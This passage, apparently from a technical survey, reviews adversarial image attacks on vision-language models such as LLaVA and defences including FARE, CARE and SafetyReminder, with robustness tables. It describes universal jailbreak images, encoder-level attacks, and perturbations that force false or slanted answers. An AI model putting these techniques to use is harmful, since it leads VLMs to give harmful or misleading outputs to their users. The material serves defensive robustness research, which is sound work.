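These results are less impressive than they look, because the same service supplies both the objective and the final score. A method that runs until the score is below 0.1 will nearly always produce an unflagged response if it succeeds. An independent judge would show whether the responses are harmless. The comparison also includes three rival defences but omits the obvious alternative of sampling several ordinary responses and choosing the one with the lowest score.

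Saglam and Kalogerias also tested 210 harmless prompts with adversarial wording and conclude that the method leaves safe answers largely intact. They base this on the fact that moderation scores did not rise, which is little evidence that the answers remained useful.

They did not test an attacker who adapts to the method, for example by eliciting harmful text that the moderation service misses. They tried to reverse the optimisation to make responses more harmful, but failed, and suggest that safety training makes the region around a prompt hard to attack. The success of Prompt Embedding Optimization (PEO), and of Dubey and colleagues' random noise, is evidence against this as a general conclusion. The reversal may have failed more because of its small steps and estimated gradients than because of the models' safety.

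### Training the encoder to ignore a perturbation

A developer can instead try to stop the perturbation before it reaches the language model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced an influential method called FARE. It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder $g$ so that an altered image $z$ produces nearly the same features as the clean image $x$ did in the original encoder, $g_0$:

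$$\min_{g} \sum_{x} \; \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \| g(z) - g_0(x) \|_2^2 .$$

The inner part uses PGD to find the most disruptive perturbation, and the outer part adjusts the encoder's weights to undo the disruption. For example, if the clean features are (1, 0) and a perturbation moves them to (0, 1), the loss is 2. If training brings the altered image's features to (0.9, 0.1), the loss falls to 0.02. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. Because the new features stay close to the old ones, a developer can put the encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

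The loss contains no instruction, and this is why it could protect across instructions. In a model like LLaVA, the image affects the answer only through the visual tokens. If a perturbation left these tokens unchanged, the answer to every question would stay the same. In the original LLaVA, a matrix $W$ turns features into visual tokens, so

$$\sigma_{\min} \|\Delta g\| \; \le \; \|W \Delta g\| \; \le \; \sigma_{\max} \|\Delta g\|,$$

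where $\Delta g$ is the change in the features and $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest factors by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The right-hand side is the defender's hope, since a small change in the features can cause only a limited change in the tokens. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, use the left-hand side to argue that an attack on the encoder alone will reach the language model, whatever the instruction.

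Two gaps remain in the defender's argument. The language model may react strongly to a small change in the tokens. Mei and colleagues also point out that FARE's loss applies to the encoder's summary vector, so it only indirectly protects the individual patch vectors that LLaVA uses.

### Clean and robust accuracy

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 with different encoders on clean images and under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. The caption score is CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. TeCoA is an older method that trains the encoder to match altered images to the names of their classes. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a successor to both. CARE trains one encoder with each loss, keeps the two similar, and averages their weights. The three robust encoders in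 the table were trained on perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Clean / 2/255 / 4/255 | Captions (COCO) | Question accuracy (VQA-v2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5% |
| CARE | 103.6 / 59.2 / 40.5 | 66.3 / 46.3 / 34.8% |

FARE prevents a complete collapse under attack but lowers clean accuracy on questions by about 6 points. Accuracy still falls by more than half at 4/255, the limit used in its training. CARE gains 4 to 6 points on attacked questions and almost nothing on captions. Its advantage is uncertain because Nguyen and colleagues probably copied the baseline scores from Schlarmann and colleagues instead of running every encoder through the same attack. The two sets of scores match to the last decimal.

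Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, report a larger improvement. They argue that an encoder can become only so robust if its features have to stay close to those of CLIP. They therefore took an encoder that other researchers had trained on altered images and text at web scale, and trained LLaVA to work with it. In a second version, they also trained LLaVA's other parts on altered images. The results below are averages over two sets of captions and four sets of questions, with attacks at 8/255.

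| Clean / attacked | Captions | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.5 / 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 / 43.5 | 49.4 / 30.2% |

The large-scale encoder is better than FARE on both clean and altered images, but the developer has to retrain the VLM around it. Adversarial training of LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder cut the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and gave no protection against the strongest attack.

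Malik and colleagues also compared the visual tokens for clean and altered images. The cosine similarity was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with their adversarially trained model. Attacks still cut that model's caption score by more than half, so small differences in the tokens can have a large effect on captions.

### Attackers who know the defence

FARE, CARE and the large-scale encoder were tested against an attacker who computes gradients through the defended model, which is a more demanding test than SafetyReminder faced. Their measured robustness still depends on the attack. At 8/255, FARE's caption score on COCO was 48.6 under a single run of a standard attack and 17.9 under a stronger sequence of attacks.

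Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to images before passing them to an ordinary LLaVA. To simulate an attacker who expects this, they averaged the attack's loss over several noisy copies of the image. The noise still raised performance from near zero to levels comparable with robust models. They say the protection does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and recommend noise only when the attacker does not know how the defender processes the image.

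### Harmful answers and false answers

SafetyReminder and Test-Time Safety Alignment both look for harmful content, so neither is designed to catch a false or slanted answer. When Zhang and colleagues' altered chart leads LLaVA to describe a falling share price as a chance to buy, a moderation service would not normally flag the answer. CroPA's target answer, "unknown", is so short that it ends before SafetyReminder's first check. A defence that encourages refusals also does not help if the attacker's target is "I am sorry".

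A robust encoder is meant to preserve the answer the model would have given to the clean image, whether or not that answer is harmful. Schlarmann and colleagues tested one such encoder, FARE, against attacks with six target texts, including a false claim about vaccines, advice to sell stocks and a link to a website. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attack produced the target text in all 150 tests with ordinary CLIP and in none with FARE.

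But a robust encoder does not stop the model from answering harmful requests that it would answer without an attack. With a clean image, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 requests when it used CLIP and 13 when it used FARE. There is also little reason to expect a robust encoder to stop FigStep, which puts readable text in the image instead of a faint perturbation.

### Images made for many instructions

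Schlarmann and colleagues also ran a jailbreak attack that uses one altered image with all 40 harmful requests. They made the images separately for each encoder, so the attack could adapt to FARE. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 24 requests with CLIP and 15 with FARE, only two more than with FARE and a clean image. At 64/255, it gave 36 with CLIP and 23 with FARE. They call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. The 2025 version of SafetyReminder used the same kind of attack but did not adapt it to the defence.

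In VEAttack, another test of this kind, Mei and colleagues alter an image to make its patch features as different as possible from the originals, without using any instruction or target text. With ordinary CLIP, a perturbation of 4/255 cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 7.1 and its accuracy on VQA-v2 from 74.5% to 38.4%. They tested robust encoders only on captions, at 8/255. Images optimised against ordinary CLIP lowered the score of LLaVA with FARE only from 102.4 to 100.4, but images optimised against FARE itself lowered it to 48.6.

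None of these evaluations uses self-interpreting images or images from CroPA or the Prompt-Agnostic Attack (PAA). The defences tested on these three kinds of image are mostly simple changes, such as rotation, noise and compression.

FARE's results still allow a partial prediction, because an image that forces "unknown" after every question must also force it after any single question. If no perturbation within 4/255 can force a chosen answer to one known question, none can do it for all questions. However, a failed attack does not prove that no such perturbation exists. A stronger attack may find one, as Attention Hijacking did on Qwen2.5-VL, where PGD mostly failed.

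The prediction also does not cover CroPA's usual limit of 16/255, which is four times the limit used to train FARE. Malik and colleagues found that attacks aiming for a chosen caption already succeeded against FARE in most cases at 8/255, though their own models resisted these attacks.

Robust encoders may also help attackers. In Mei and colleagues' tests, images made on TeCoA lowered the caption score of LLaVA with FARE to 25.1, below the 48.6 from attacking FARE directly. At 16/255, images made on ordinary CLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 55.2, and images made on FARE lowered it to 8.9. Mei and colleagues suggest that attacking a robust encoder requires larger changes in the features, which disrupt other models too.
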